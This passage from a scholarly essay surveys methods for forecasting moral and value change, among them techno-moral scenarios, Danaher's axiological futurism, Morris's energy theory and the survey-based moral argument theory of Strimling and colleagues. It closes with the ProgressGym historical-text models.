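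Swierstra and colleagues meant their scenarios to enhance the "techno-moral imagination" and so broaden public and political deliberation about new technologies. This purpose answers part of Brey's criticism, although they wrote two years before he published it. In a passage that Arnaldi quotes, they distinguish "describing possible moral change from evaluating it". They deliberately left out a verdict because they wanted readers to think about the change before judging it.

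For example, someone who reads the story of the obesity pill may wonder why people who refuse other treatments already have to justify themselves. That is a good question even if the story never comes true.

This defence is less convincing for hidden issues, because readers can't use a story to think about a problem that isn't in it. If the company that makes the obesity pill secretly sold data about who had stopped taking it, and nobody in the story found out, there would be no controversy and readers would never consider the issue. Scenario writers could reduce this risk by first carrying out an assessment such as Brey's anticipatory technology ethics, then including its most serious findings whether or not they expect those findings to cause public controversy.

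Defending scenarios as aids to the imagination also has a drawback. If their purpose is to change how people think, a story's accuracy is not enough to show whether it works. The evidence has to come from the people who read the scenarios or act them out.

### Scenarios in workshops

Organisations now use scenarios with many kinds of people. The Rathenau Instituut wrote a short "techno-moral vignette" about 3D bioprinting, which builds structures out of living cells. The institute's *Toekomstscenario* introduces 18-year-old twins who make videos, in a future where body artists cultivate cells. The institute says the story is meant to start a discussion of opportunities and risks and is not a prediction.

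*D3.1 Evolution of advanced TechEthos scenarios* (Buchinger, Mehnert et al., 2023) reports that the TechEthos project, which also produced the enhanced version of anticipatory technology ethics, involved experts in its scenarios and held workshops where stakeholders and citizens played a specially designed game. Scenarios in another project, NAP4DIVE, might describe a future in which cell cultures and computer models have replaced animal tests in developing drugs for brain diseases. 4TU suggests that such scenarios have normative potential as well as being useful for foresight. Participants could discuss, for instance, which future they want and what would have to change before a regulator trusted a drug developed without animal tests.

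The method is also used in technology companies, where Keeling and colleagues use fictional stories and guided role-play with product and engineering teams. They define moral imagination as the capacity to recognise that one's own view of a decision is limited and to imagine other perspectives that reveal new considerations. This definition is more useful than most because researchers could measure moral imagination, at least roughly, by counting the considerations a team mentions.

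Little evidence shows that participants' thinking changes. Keeling and colleagues illustrate their approach with a case study, which cannot show what the same engineers would have thought after an ordinary discussion of the same length. Even if participants said they had learned a lot, they might have enjoyed the role-play and gone back to designing the product as before.

A better test would randomly assign teams to either a scenario workshop or an ordinary discussion with the same facilitator. Before and after the session, and again six months later, each team would list the people its product could affect and the reasons for and against building it. Judges who did not know which session a team had attended would count the new considerations and rate their relevance. The researchers would also check whether any team had changed its product.

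Researchers should also test whether a vivid story narrows people's imagination, as it might. A team that has spent an afternoon acting out covert filming may think of little else when it discusses camera glasses, and overlook the blind users who depend on them. The researchers could give some teams one story and others two stories with opposite endings, then compare the range of considerations the teams list.

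## Axiological futurism

A techno-ethical scenario describes one path a society could take, which its authors have to choose. In axiological futurism, Danaher wants researchers to map the value systems a society could have and work out what might move it from one to another. He acknowledges that people speculated about future values long before he named the subject. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, for example, imagined a religion that values data above everything else. Danaher objects that such authors tend to focus on one technology or one favourite theory.

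He also thinks that people who study the risks of climate change or advanced AI often imagine great changes in technology but hardly any in values. This could bias them in either direction. A wider search might find good futures they have overlooked, or it might show that good futures are rare.

Axiological futurism can be descriptive, the study of how values are likely to change, or normative, the study of how they should change. A descriptive futurist might predict that by 2060 most people will think it cruel to switch off a household robot, without having an opinion on whether it is. Danaher notes that some American judges have decided constitutional cases partly out of a desire to be on the "right side of history". These judges use a descriptive forecast to answer a normative question, which Swierstra calls moral futurism. This makes sense only if they have some reason to think that later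 generations will be wiser.

### The axiological possibility space

The axiological possibility space is the set of all possible value systems. These systems can differ in what they treat as good, who counts morally, how people rank these, and what attitude people take to them.

The number of possible value systems grows very quickly as more distinctions are added. Suppose a society has only three values: privacy, safety and convenience. Without ties, people can rank them in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. If each of four classes of being (humans, animals, robots and ecosystems) may or may not count morally, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible circles of concern, and 6 × 16 = 96 value systems. If people can also choose either to maximise each value or merely to protect it, there are 768. Danaher gives ten examples of goods, including pleasure, knowledge, money and food. Leaving aside which beings count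 morally, ten goods can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways.

Most of these systems aren't worth studying. Half of the 96 exclude humans, and Danaher gives the example of a society that recognises no good except the pleasure of scratching one's knees. Forecasters can also ignore most systems if values change one step at a time. From any of the 96, a society has only six possible next steps: swapping the top two values, swapping the bottom two, or admitting or excluding one of the four classes. The possibilities multiply with each further step, so a forecast of the next step should be more reliable than a forecast of where the society will end up.

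Danaher concentrates on values, or what people think is good, and largely leaves out norms, their rules of conduct, because he thinks norms depend on values. If people don't believe that animals can be harmed, they won't think they wrong a dog by kicking it. He grants that philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant might say that values depend on norms instead. Forecasters who look only at values would miss some changes in norms. The Dutch law on organ donation, for instance, may have changed without any change in the underlying values.

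Some critics doubt that anyone can explore this space. People have trouble imagining a world with different moral rules, which philosophers and psychologists call imaginative resistance. A reader who accepts dragons in a novel may refuse to accept that killing unwanted babies is right in the novel's world.

Danaher replies that researchers still dispute the nature of imaginative resistance, and that this resistance is mainly a problem for the normative version. A descriptive futurist only has to describe another value system, much as historians of science describe belief in phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. He also suggests taking existing values to extremes, for example by imagining caring for robots as much as for humans.

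This is mostly convincing, but historians can use letters and court records to correct their mistakes, and futurists have no similar evidence. Imaginative resistance could also lead futurists to leave a value system they find repugnant off the map without noticing, so the map is likely to be least reliable about the changes that would shock them most. Recruiting futurists who are shocked by different things would help.

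### Drivers of change and ways to study them

Danaher divides the causes of value change into intellectual and material drivers. Intellectual drivers include arguments, such as a philosopher showing that two common beliefs conflict, as well as fear and the example of an attractive person. Material drivers are changes in how people live. Danaher thinks it is probably not a coincidence that countries abolished slavery after the industrial revolution began, because machines reduced the need for slave labour. He expects the two kinds of driver to reinforce each other, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

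He then describes three groups of methods. Logical space methods distinguish the things people can mean by a value. Danaher's example is an analysis of political freedom by the philosophers Christian List and Laura Valentini. Theories of freedom differ over whether someone has to interfere with you to make you less free or only has to be able to, and over whether justified interference counts. These two differences produce four conceptions of freedom, illustrated here with a burglar and a tenant.

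| | Any interference counts | Only unjustified interference counts |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone has to interfere** | A burglar in prison is less free | A burglar in prison is less free only if the sentence is unjust |
| **It is enough that someone could interfere** | A tenant is less free if the landlord could use the sensors in her home to control what she does, even if he never does | The tenant is less free only if such control would be unjustified |

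A table like this can help a forecaster notice changes that a poll would miss. If tenants began to resent the landlord's power itself, they would move from the top row to the bottom, but they would tell a pollster both before and after that freedom matters to them. The method becomes difficult with more than two or three dimensions, so Danaher suggests using computers for those cases.

Causal relationship methods use history, comparisons between cultures, and experiments to identify what makes values change. For example, people in Japan generally use and accept robots more than people in most Western countries, so studies of Japan may indicate how Westerners will feel once robots are common. But the Japanese may have bought more robots because they already liked them. A better study would measure attitudes in nursing homes before and after robots arrived, and compare them with attitudes in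 similar homes that had none.

Danaher also cites the Moral Machine, an experiment by researchers at MIT that presented millions of people with dilemmas about whom a driverless car should sacrifice. People from different cultures ranked the potential victims differently. This is useful evidence of each culture's current priorities, but a single experiment can't show how those priorities are changing.

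Collective intelligence methods help a group carry out this work together. Danaher and his colleagues used one to study how technology might change social governance. Members of an interdisciplinary group first produced as many ideas as they could, then criticised and added to one another's, and finally agreed on a draft list of research questions. Danaher says the members couldn't have produced this list alone.

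These group methods are mainly meant to prevent narrow framing. A single author often follows one technology and assumes everything else stays the same. Danaher mentions George Orwell's *1984* and Dave Eggers's *The Circle*, two novels about societies under nearly perfect surveillance. A group can consider surveillance, genetic engineering and robots together, though Danaher warns that one member may dominate or everyone may drift into the same opinion. The inventors of Delphi kept their experts apart for much the same reason. People with similar backgrounds may also overlook the same things, as Helmer's planners probably did in 1966.

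### Morris's theory of energy and values

Danaher based his own map partly on a theory about energy from the archaeologist Ian Morris. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), Morris recalls watching an old man in a Greek village ride past on a donkey while his wife walked beside him under a heavy sack. When a student asked why she wasn't riding, the man said that she didn't have a donkey.

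Morris wanted to explain why this seemed natural to the man and selfish to his visitors. He argues that the way people obtain energy determines how they organise their society, and that each kind of organisation goes with its own values. He compares attitudes to hierarchy and violence over the last 20,000 years. The table below combines his account with Danaher's summary of it.

| Source of energy | Equality and hierarchy | Violence |
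|---|---|---|
| Wild plants and animals | Foragers value equality, partly because they have to share when food is plentiful. Men and women do different work | Fairly tolerant |
| Domesticated plants and animals | Farmers value hierarchy and justify unequal wealth. They prize women's sexual purity because families hand down land | Less tolerant, though the state may be very violent |
| Fossil fuels | People value political equality and equality between men and women, but are more willing to accept unequal wealth | Very intolerant |

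On this account the old man had the values of a farming society and Morris those of a fossil-fuel society.

*Fueling Value Change* (Ranalli, 2016) describes two patterns in the theory. As societies capture more energy per person, they steadily become less tolerant of violence, but their tolerance of hierarchy tends to rise with farming and fall again with fossil fuels. A forecaster in 1700 who extended the trend from foraging to farming would therefore have correctly predicted less tolerance of violence but wrongly predicted more tolerance of hierarchy.

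According to Pitetti (2017), in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, farming communities whose values suit farming are more likely to last than those with other values, so eventually nearly all farming communities share them. But a community can hold unsuitable values for decades. In the 1930s, fascist Italy and liberal Britain both burned coal, yet they held different values. Morris could fairly reply that only one of the two systems lasted, but that would not have helped someone in 1935 forecast the values of 1940.

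Morris suspects that most other values follow patterns similar to those he examined, and says critics might falsify his argument by showing that they don't. A critic could try this with attitudes to honesty or privacy. But the evidence on early foragers is bound to be weak. According to a summary of the book published by IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, foragers who have encountered farming or fossil fuels have probably picked up some outside values, so they may be a poor guide to earlier foragers.

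Morris also predicts that the values we hold dearest will very likely stop being helpful "at some point fairly soon", and that people will then abandon them for a fourth, post-fossil-fuel set. This is too vague to count as a value forecast, and it is unclear whether the amount of energy or its source should trigger the change. A country that replaces coal with an equal amount of solar power should keep its values if the amount matters, but change them if the source does. Danaher's summary includes nuclear and renewable energy in the fossil-fuel stage, which suggests that the amount matters, while Morris's name for the fourth stage suggests that the source does.

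### Three kinds of intelligence

Danaher replaces energy with intelligence, arguing that people need intelligence to invent ways of capturing energy. He defines intelligence as the capacity to solve problems across different environments. He distinguishes individual, group and machine intelligence, and draws them as the corners of a triangle. He expects a society to adopt values that protect and encourage the kind of intelligence it relies on.

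| Corner | Technologies | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Individual intelligence | Tools, and drugs or implants that enhance people's abilities | Responsibility, agency, self-determination, moral equality |
| Collective intelligence | Networks and communications | Solidarity, cohesion, common ownership, the common good |
| Artificial intelligence | AI and robots | Leisure, recreation, idleness, abundance |

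If a student is bad at mathematics, people near the individual corner might give her a tutor or a drug to improve her concentration. People near the collective corner might put her in a team with others who are good at it. People near the artificial corner would have a machine do the mathematics, leaving her free to do something else, such as swimming.

The corners are ideal types, deliberate simplifications that no real society matches. Danaher thinks that societies have spent most of history somewhere between the individual and collective corners, and that AI has added a third alternative. He expects the triangle to describe the choices people face over the coming decades.

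He admits that the model is too simple, includes only one technological cause, and seems to leave out current moral disputes such as those over identity politics. It therefore has the narrow framing he warns other authors about. The model also assumes that humans will remain the main beneficiaries of machines' work. He recognises that people might come to treat machines as the primary moral subjects, but considers this less feasible in the short to medium term. As a result, the triangle is little help in predicting whether people will grant robots moral status, one of the more obvious ways AI could change the circle of concern.

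Danaher doesn't say what evidence would refute the model, but its central claim is causal and could turn out to be false. He thinks that encouraging a technology also encourages the corresponding values, and vice versa. Communication networks have spread widely since the 1990s, so if he is right, support for solidarity and common ownership should have risen, other things being equal, and most where people adopted the networks earliest. If surveys showed the reverse, that would be evidence against the collective corner of the model.

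The values at each corner should also change together. If heavy users of AI came to care more about leisure but also more about taking responsibility for their own lives, Danaher would have grouped the values wrongly.

The triangle assumes that a society's position consists of three shares that add up to 100%, such as 50% individual, 30% collective and 20% artificial. If the artificial share rises to 40%, the other two must lose 20 points between them. But if a country used AI to tutor its students and coordinate its research teams, its people might come to value self-reliance, cooperation and leisure all more than before. A defender could answer that the shares represent priorities, which are always relative. That would justify the triangle, but it could then show only which values had become more important relative to the others, not whether people cared more or less about any of them.

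A defender of the model could explain away almost any result, because real societies never match the ideal types and causation runs in both directions. To test the model fairly, researchers would have to decide in advance where each society is in the triangle and which survey questions represent each corner.

### Realistic possibilities

Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, agrees that futurists should ignore far-fetched value systems, but thinks Danaher draws the boundary in the wrong place. Danaher narrows the range of value systems partly by relying on goods philosophers already discuss. Hopster objects that people clearly articulated sustainability as a value only in the last decades of the twentieth century, and that it doesn't seem to reduce to any of the goods on Danaher's list. He adds that people first understood privacy as something physical and later as a matter of information.

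Hopster starts from the idea of a real possibility, anything that could develop from the state of the world at a particular time. Nobody knows exactly what these possibilities are, so futurists should look for realistic ones, meaning those that seem real on the best available knowledge. A possibility is realistic only if nothing we know rules it out and something supports it, such as a well-understood mechanism or a historical precedent.

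It is a realistic possibility that by 2050 most Europeans will think it wrong to own a private car. Climate change could cause this shift, and Hopster notes that people in Western societies have already begun to treat carbon emissions as a moral matter. We can't strictly rule out a future in which most Europeans think it wrong to own a blue car, but we have no evidence for it.

Hopster suggests several ways to find realistic possibilities. One is to look for practices that are gaining or losing moral significance. In England, for instance, people treated birth outside marriage as a serious moral matter until the early twentieth century, but now hardly treat it as one. Another is to ask what problems societies will face, because he thinks moral norms often develop in response to shared problems. He also wants a better account of what keeps values stable.

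His most useful suggestion for forecasters is to look for early signs of change. Disagreement about a value might mean that it is about to change, and a value that has survived a lot of criticism might be more stable than one that nobody has questioned. Researchers could investigate this by using old surveys to see how divided people were on each moral question and which answers later changed.

The criterion removes absurd possibilities but leaves many others. History provides precedents for both equality and slavery, and for both chastity and sexual freedom. Hopster accepts that there may be too many realistic possibilities to consider, and doubts that anyone can say which are most likely. For practical purposes, he therefore recommends starting with the changes that would do the most harm, then checking whether they are realistic.

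Hopster takes this approach from debates about climate policy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged it highly unlikely that a major Atlantic current would collapse this century, but he considers the collapse realistic and harmful enough for planners to take seriously. Similarly, a company that makes home sensors could ask whether residents might come to regard the sensors as spies. If that is realistic and would make the product harmful, the company should make the sensors easy to remove. This is close to Collingridge's advice to choose designs that tolerate error.

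However, someone still has to decide which changes would be harmful, and will probably judge them by present values, as with an ethical checklist. If a company can prepare for only one change, it also needs at least a rough idea of whether a very harmful change is much less likely than a moderately harmful one.

### Selection arguments

Much of the informal work on future values comes from longtermists, who give great weight to the effects of our actions on the far future. In *Predicting what future people value*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jim Buhler argues against the view that our descendants' values will be either much like ours or impossible to predict. He points out that values have changed throughout history and sees no reason to think our generation is special. He also considers the question neglected and proposes a research agenda, which includes whether competition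 will favour some values over others.

*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* takes up that question. People who want to settle space for its own sake will probably claim more of it than people who worry about polluting it. Other things being equal, those who end up with the most resources will therefore have values that favour expansion. Buhler thinks this selection could occur between civilisations or among competing groups within one. He expects it to be much stronger within a civilisation, unless that civilisation fixes its values early.

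This resembles Morris's mechanism, with expansion in place of survival. But Morris can look for evidence in thousands of years of archaeology, while nobody has yet observed a civilisation spreading through space.

Buhler regards the thesis as trivially true and is uncertain only about how strong the effect would be. He gives a good reason to think it might be weak. Suppose one civilisation wants to fill the universe with happy people, and a rival wants only to expand. The first can expand as fast as possible and start creating happy people once there is nothing left to claim. If it is patient, it loses very little by having better values. This strategy wouldn't help people who object to some part of the expansion. One commenter imagines that advanced technology might require programs that suffer, in which case a civilisation that refused to create them would fall behind.

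Other commenters also doubted the strength of the effect. One thought that the people trying to control advanced AI are more expansionist than average, but not much more. Another pointed out that if even mildly expansionist civilisations can travel at close to the speed of light, the most expansionist ones can't go much faster. Buhler cites the economist Robin Hanson's view that we live in an unusual "Dream Time", when many people are free to value almost anything. If Hanson is right, weak selection today is poor evidence that selection will stay weak, but this also makes the thesis harder to test.

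Selection also requires people to pass on their values. Suppose couples in one group have three children on average and 60% of those children keep their parents' values, while couples in a second group have two children and 95% keep them. The first group passes its values to 1.8 children per couple and the second to 1.9, so the second group's values become more common relative to the first's, despite its smaller families. Researchers could measure family size and how many children keep their parents' values in real religious groups, which would at least show how strong this kind of selection is on Earth.

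When a reader asked what research on future values had achieved, Buhler replied that earlier authors had contributed important considerations, but that he wouldn't call them successful predictions. In another reply, he said he had become more sympathetic to some version of the view he had criticised. In *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, Buhler (2025) sets out an argument that beliefs about how to improve the far future depend on intuitions that the available evidence neither clearly supports nor undermines. The same seems true of most claims about what space-faring civilisations will value.

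### What remains testable

Danaher calls axiological futurism "an exercise in informed speculation" and says it can't be a science in the strict sense. History happens only once, and people react to predictions about themselves. He is surely right about humanity's path over several centuries, but some parts of the project are easier to check.

A map of possible values fails if a value that isn't on it becomes important. Judging by the review in Reason, Rescher's list of changing American values did not include the natural environment, although sustainability became a widely accepted value within a few decades. Futurists could publish their maps now, and others could check every ten years whether any new value had appeared that wasn't on them. This would test the maps only if they left some values out, since a map of every conceivable value could never fail.

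Claims about causes are more testable, provided they include dates and measurements. Danaher's triangle, for example, implies that people who rely more on machines will care less about work and more about leisure. The World Values Survey already records how important people in many countries consider work and leisure. A futurist could predict that between 2026 and 2036 the importance people give to work will fall most in the countries where the use of AI at work grows fastest. If it fell just as much in the other countries, the cause would more likely be something common to all the countries, such as an ageing population.

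## Forecasting moral opinion from survey data

Some researchers use surveys to forecast what share of people will hold a particular view in a given year. These forecasts are narrower than Danaher's maps of possible values, but anyone can check them against the next survey.

### Generational replacement

The simplest forecast needs only a breakdown of opinion by age. If young adults accept something that old adults reject, and people mostly keep the views they formed when young, acceptance will rise as the old die, a process called generational replacement.

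Suppose a fifth of a country's adults die and young people take their place. If support for an opinion is 30 percentage points higher among the newcomers than among the people they replace, overall support rises by 0.2 × 30 = 6 points without anyone changing their mind. An adult life lasts about 60 years, so replacing a fifth of adults takes roughly 12 years, and support rises by about half a point a year.

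The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart made the best-known forecast of this kind in 1971. He thought that the generation raised in security after the Second World War would care less about economic stability and more about self-expression and individual rights, and that these "post-materialist" values would spread as this generation replaced its elders. In *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (2008), he reviewed more than three decades of surveys and concluded that the change had happened.

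Inglehart was assessing his own forecast with an index he had designed. Respondents have to choose between goals such as fighting rising prices and protecting free speech, so a year of high inflation could change their answers without much change in their deeper values. Even so, his forecast has a much better record than Rescher's list from the 1960s, because Inglehart specified the direction of change, its cause and a way to measure it.

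Replacement is usually only part of the story, because people who stay in the population also change their minds. If r is the share of adults replaced, n the newcomers' support, o the support among those they replace, and w the average change among everyone else, then:

change in support = r × (n − o) + (1 − r) × w

In the example above, a fall of 7.5 points among the other four-fifths would cancel 12 years of replacement.

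American support for same-sex marriage rose too quickly for generational replacement alone to explain it. In Gallup's polls, support rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2023. About 45% of adults would have been replaced in that time, so even if the newcomers were 50 points more favourable than the people they replaced, replacement would account for only about half of the rise. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) say that American moral opinion more generally has also changed too quickly for replacement to explain, and conclude that individual liberals and conservatives have both adopted more liberal views.

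Inglehart's theory also doesn't explain why opinion changes faster on some issues than on others. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, point out that researchers in his tradition have listed norms they expect to move in a certain direction, but have not tried to explain the different speeds.

### How moral argument theory works

Pontus Strimling, Irina Vartanova, Kimmo Eriksson and Fredrik Jansson developed moral argument theory to explain those speeds. It relies on a finding from moral psychology that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty matter to nearly everyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity matter mainly to conservatives. Liberals therefore hear more persuasive arguments for one side of an issue than for the other. They gradually move to that side, and conservatives follow as they meet more people who hold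 the view. *The Connection Between Moral Positions and Moral Arguments Drives Opinion Change* (Jansson, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) tested the theory on 44 years of American polling and reported that its predictions were highly accurate.

To measure the argument advantage of an opinion, researchers ask people a yes-or-no moral question and show them a list of general arguments. Each person ticks the arguments that support their own answer, and then those they expect from the other side. For each widely accepted argument, the researchers subtract the share of people who chose it for one side from the share who chose it for the other. The argument advantage is the average of these differences, so it lies between −1 and 1.

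The figures below are invented, and a real list would be longer. The question is whether cafés should allow glasses that can record.

| Argument | Chosen for allowing them | Chosen for banning them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone suffers emotionally | 10% | 50% | −0.40 |
| Someone is denied their rights | 35% | 45% | −0.10 |
| Some people are treated differently from others | 20% | 10% | +0.10 |
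| Someone's freedom of choice is restricted | 75% | 15% | +0.60 |

The average is +0.05, a slight advantage for allowing the glasses. If a scandal led another 25% of people to choose emotional suffering as an argument for a ban, the ban would have the advantage.

NEST-ethics catalogues the arguments people are likely to use, whereas this method estimates how much those arguments favour each side. The scores seem fairly robust. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) reports that women and men, old and young, and even supporters and opponents of an opinion give it much the same score.

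The theory also has a mathematical model. Let l be the share of liberals who hold the opinion with the advantage, c the share of conservatives who hold it, q the share of liberals in the population, and p the share of everyone who holds it. In each time step, a person has a small chance d of hearing an argument for someone else's opinion. If that opinion differs from their own, a conservative switches with probability s whichever side the argument supports. A liberal switches to the favoured opinion with probability s, but away from it only with probability (1 − a)s, where a is the size of the advantage. This gives:

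change in l = ds × [a(1 − l)p − (1 − a)(1 − q)(l − c)]

change in c = dsq × (l − c)

Suppose half of the population is liberal, half of each group holds the opinion, a is 0.4 and ds is 0.1. In the first step, support among liberals rises by 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.01, or one percentage point. Support among conservatives doesn't change, because the two groups start with equal support. In the second step, the gap is one point, and support among conservatives rises by a twentieth of a point. The gap widens for a while and then closes. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2024), in *A cultural evolution theory for contemporary polarization trends in moral opinions*, link this pattern to the idea that each group's opinion follows an S-shaped curve, with the conservatives' curve coming later. On this account, two groups can be polarised for years while moving in the same direction.

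The model assumes that the arguments stay fixed, so it allows no lasting reversal. An opinion with the advantage eventually wins in both groups.

### From argument advantage to a forecast

The actual forecasts use a simpler formula. They work with log-odds, written logit(y) = log(y/(1 − y)), where y is the share of people who hold the opinion. This scale stops a forecast from going below 0% or above 100%, and makes change slow down near both ends. If T is the starting year, τ the number of years ahead and AA the argument advantage, then:

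logit(future share) = logit(share in year T) + (α + β × AA) × τ

The researchers calibrated α and β with the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans many of the same moral questions since the 1970s. They estimated how fast each opinion had been changing, then fitted a straight line relating these speeds to the argument advantages. Using data up to 2018, they got an α of about 0 and a β of 0.24. The arguments therefore determine the forecast's direction, while past data are used to estimate how much change to expect from a given advantage.

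An opinion with an advantage of 0.2 gains 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048 log-odds a year. In ten years, support for it would rise from 50% to 62%, or from 90% to 94%. Support for allowing the recording glasses, with an advantage of 0.05, would rise from 50% to only 53%. A forecaster would need very good measurements to be confident even of the direction of change.

Strimling and his co-authors first tested the method by forecasting 63 opinions in 2018 from earlier starting points. They compared the results with forecasts that extended each opinion's past trend and forecasts that assumed no change. Starting from 2010, the root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, was about 4.5 percentage points for argument advantage, 5.3 for past trends and 6.7 for no change. Starting from 2016, argument advantage and past trends were about equally accurate.

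This exercise was slightly easier than real forecasting because the researchers already knew how opinion had developed when they designed it. It also assumed that people in 2010 would have given the same argument scores. The 2025 study acknowledges that nobody has directly tested whether the scores are stable over time. They may shift because people who have watched one side win may find it easier to think of respectable arguments for that side.

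### The test in 2021

Strimling and colleagues ran a stronger test by registering forecasts for 102 opinions before the next General Social Survey data came out. They had expected a 2020 survey, but the pandemic delayed the interviews, which ran from December 2020 to May 2021. They therefore increased the predicted changes by half, from two years' worth to three. The published forecasts also include a small correction to the model's parameters, which shifted every forecast slightly.

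The survey included 60 of the 102 opinions. Argument advantage predicted the right direction for 68% of them, compared with 60% for past trends and the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers then removed 14 opinions connected to the protests after George Floyd's murder or the attack on the US Capitol, such as views on police violence and on free speech for people who advocate a military coup. The share predicted correctly rose to 76% for argument advantage but only to 61% for past trends.

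The forecasts were less accurate about the size of the changes. The table shows the typical error in percentage points for all 60 opinions, the remaining 46, and some individual issues.

| Opinions | Argument advantage | Past trend | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Without the 14 linked to events | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Homosexuality | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Abortion | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
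| Legal marijuana | 5.5 | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| Spanking children | 9.7 | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Free speech for advocates of a coup | 12.7 | 12.5 | 11.3 |

The method beat the forecast of no change, which was the standard the researchers had set in advance. The difference was statistically significant but small. Across all 60 opinions, the forecasts explained 13% of the variation in how much opinion changed, compared with 11% for past trends. Without the 14 opinions linked to events, the figures were 39% and 15%.

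It is reasonable to exclude opinions that a sudden event disturbed when testing whether arguments drive gradual change, although the researchers had not planned to do this. But anyone who relied on the forecasts in 2018 could not have known which 14 to ignore, so 68% is the fairer measure of how useful they were. The 60 results were also not fully independent. They fell into 21 themes, and opinions on related questions, such as those about abortion, would probably move together.

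### The change of survey mode

The pandemic also forced the General Social Survey to replace face-to-face interviews with a web questionnaire, which people were invited by post to complete. The response rate fell from 60% in 2018 to 17%. Some of the apparent changes in opinion may therefore have occurred because different people answered, or because people were franker without an interviewer.

The results for spanking suggest this mattered. A forecast of no change missed by almost 12 points after only three years, although no obvious event had changed people's minds about disciplining children. All three methods were also less accurate over these three years than over the four years from 2014 to 2018.

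The survey's switch from in-person to online answers could have made the theory look worse by adding noise, but it could also have made it look better. Most opinions with an argument advantage are liberal. If the people who answered online were more liberal than those who used to answer in person, and the survey's weights did not fully correct for this, many forecasts would have seemed to get the direction of change right even if nobody had changed their mind. Forecasts based on past trends would have benefited from the same error, because those trends are mostly liberal too. The comparison between argument advantage and past trends is therefore probably more trustworthy than the comparison between argument advantage and a forecast of no change.

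The General Social Survey brought back face-to-face interviews in 2022, alongside web questionnaires. Researchers can check the 2021 result by scoring the forecasts separately for people who answered in person and people who answered online, adjusting for differences between the two groups. If the forecasts worked only for the online group, the change in survey mode would be the likely reason for the 2021 result.

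### The forecasts to 2030

The researchers also published forecasts for every second year up to 2030. They expect these to become more accurate relative to the alternatives over time, because the effects of events should fade while the effects of arguments accumulate. A later failure would thus be stronger evidence against the theory than the errors of 2021.

Recent polls on homosexuality are a reason for caution about the theory, which predicts growing acceptance. In the 2025 study, the view that homosexuality can be justified had the largest argument advantage of any opinion. But Gallup found that the share of Americans who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71% in 2022 to 64% in 2023, and was still 64% in 2025. That is below the 67% Gallup recorded in 2018, the year from which most of the forecasts start.

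Gallup words its question differently from the General Social Survey, so its results can't show whether the forecasts were right. A better test would compare the model's forecasts for 2022 and 2024 with the General Social Survey's results for those years, question by question, and do the same for forecasts that extend past trends or assume no change. A fall of a few points could also be temporary. However, the decline is concentrated among conservatives, which is harder to explain with the theory. According to Gallup, Republican support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2022 to 41% in 2025. In the model, conservatives move more slowly than liberals but in the same direction. If Republicans are still moving away from liberals in 2030, something the model leaves out, such as loyalty to party leaders, would have to explain it.

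### Other countries

The 2025 study looked for the same pattern in surveys from 94 societies, comparing changes in opinion on 33 issues with argument scores from people in Greece and the United States. The two countries' scores were almost identical. Across the issues, the correlation between argument advantage and the speed of change was 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect match. Change was also faster in societies that relied more on arguments about harm and fairness than on other kinds. An earlier American study, *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* (Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2023), found a correlation of 0.79 across 35 policies.

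These correlations describe changes that had already happened, so they are weaker evidence of forecasting skill than the 2021 test. But they make it less likely that the theory just describes recent American politics.

The clearest failed prediction concerned the view that legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens. It had one of the largest argument advantages, but support for it fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that growing numbers of immigrants may have worried people about the social and economic consequences, which are not part of the theory. Smaller failures included the view that parents should not beat their children. The arguments favoured it, yet acceptance of beating rose slightly in the 35 countries with data.

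The explanation for the immigration result is plausible, but it points to a general problem with the theory, which accounts for changes in opinion but not for changes in the world. A new technology can change the world at least as much as immigration does.

### The social scientists' tournament

Social scientists could in principle allow for such changes. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann et al., 2023) tested how well they forecast in practice. Teams of researchers received past data and made forecasts for each month of the following year, on subjects including political preferences, polarisation, life satisfaction, the mood of social media posts, and racial and gender bias. In the first tournament, 86 teams submitted 359 forecasts. Six months later the organisers released new data and ran a second tournament, in which 120 teams submitted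 546 forecasts.

The organisers compared the teams' forecasts with those of three simple statistical methods. One predicted the average of past values, one fitted a straight line to them, and one used a random walk, in which the next value equals the last one plus a random change. On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than these methods. They also did no better than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public, which fits Sackman's evidence about experts and laypeople.

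Teams were more accurate when they had expertise in the subject, combined several disciplines, used simpler models and based their forecasts on past data. This suggests that a theory is more useful for adjusting a simple statistical forecast than for replacing it.

The tournament was probably too short to show what experts know about value change. Racial attitudes rarely move far in twelve months, and the first forecasts covered a year of the pandemic. Some of the subjects, such as the mood of social media posts, aren't values. An expert who understood why attitudes change over twenty years might predict one year's change no better than a straight-line extrapolation. Still, given this result and the rarity of longer tests, the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that expertise improves long-range forecasts.

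### Learning moral change from historical texts

Machine learning lets researchers look further back than surveys can. For *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, including books, newspapers and legal documents. They wanted to help AI systems anticipate moral progress, so that the systems wouldn't entrench the moral mistakes of their own time. They further trained two versions of Meta's language model Llama 3 on the texts of one century at a time. This produced 18 models, two for each century from the 13th to the 21st, to stand in for the people of the period.

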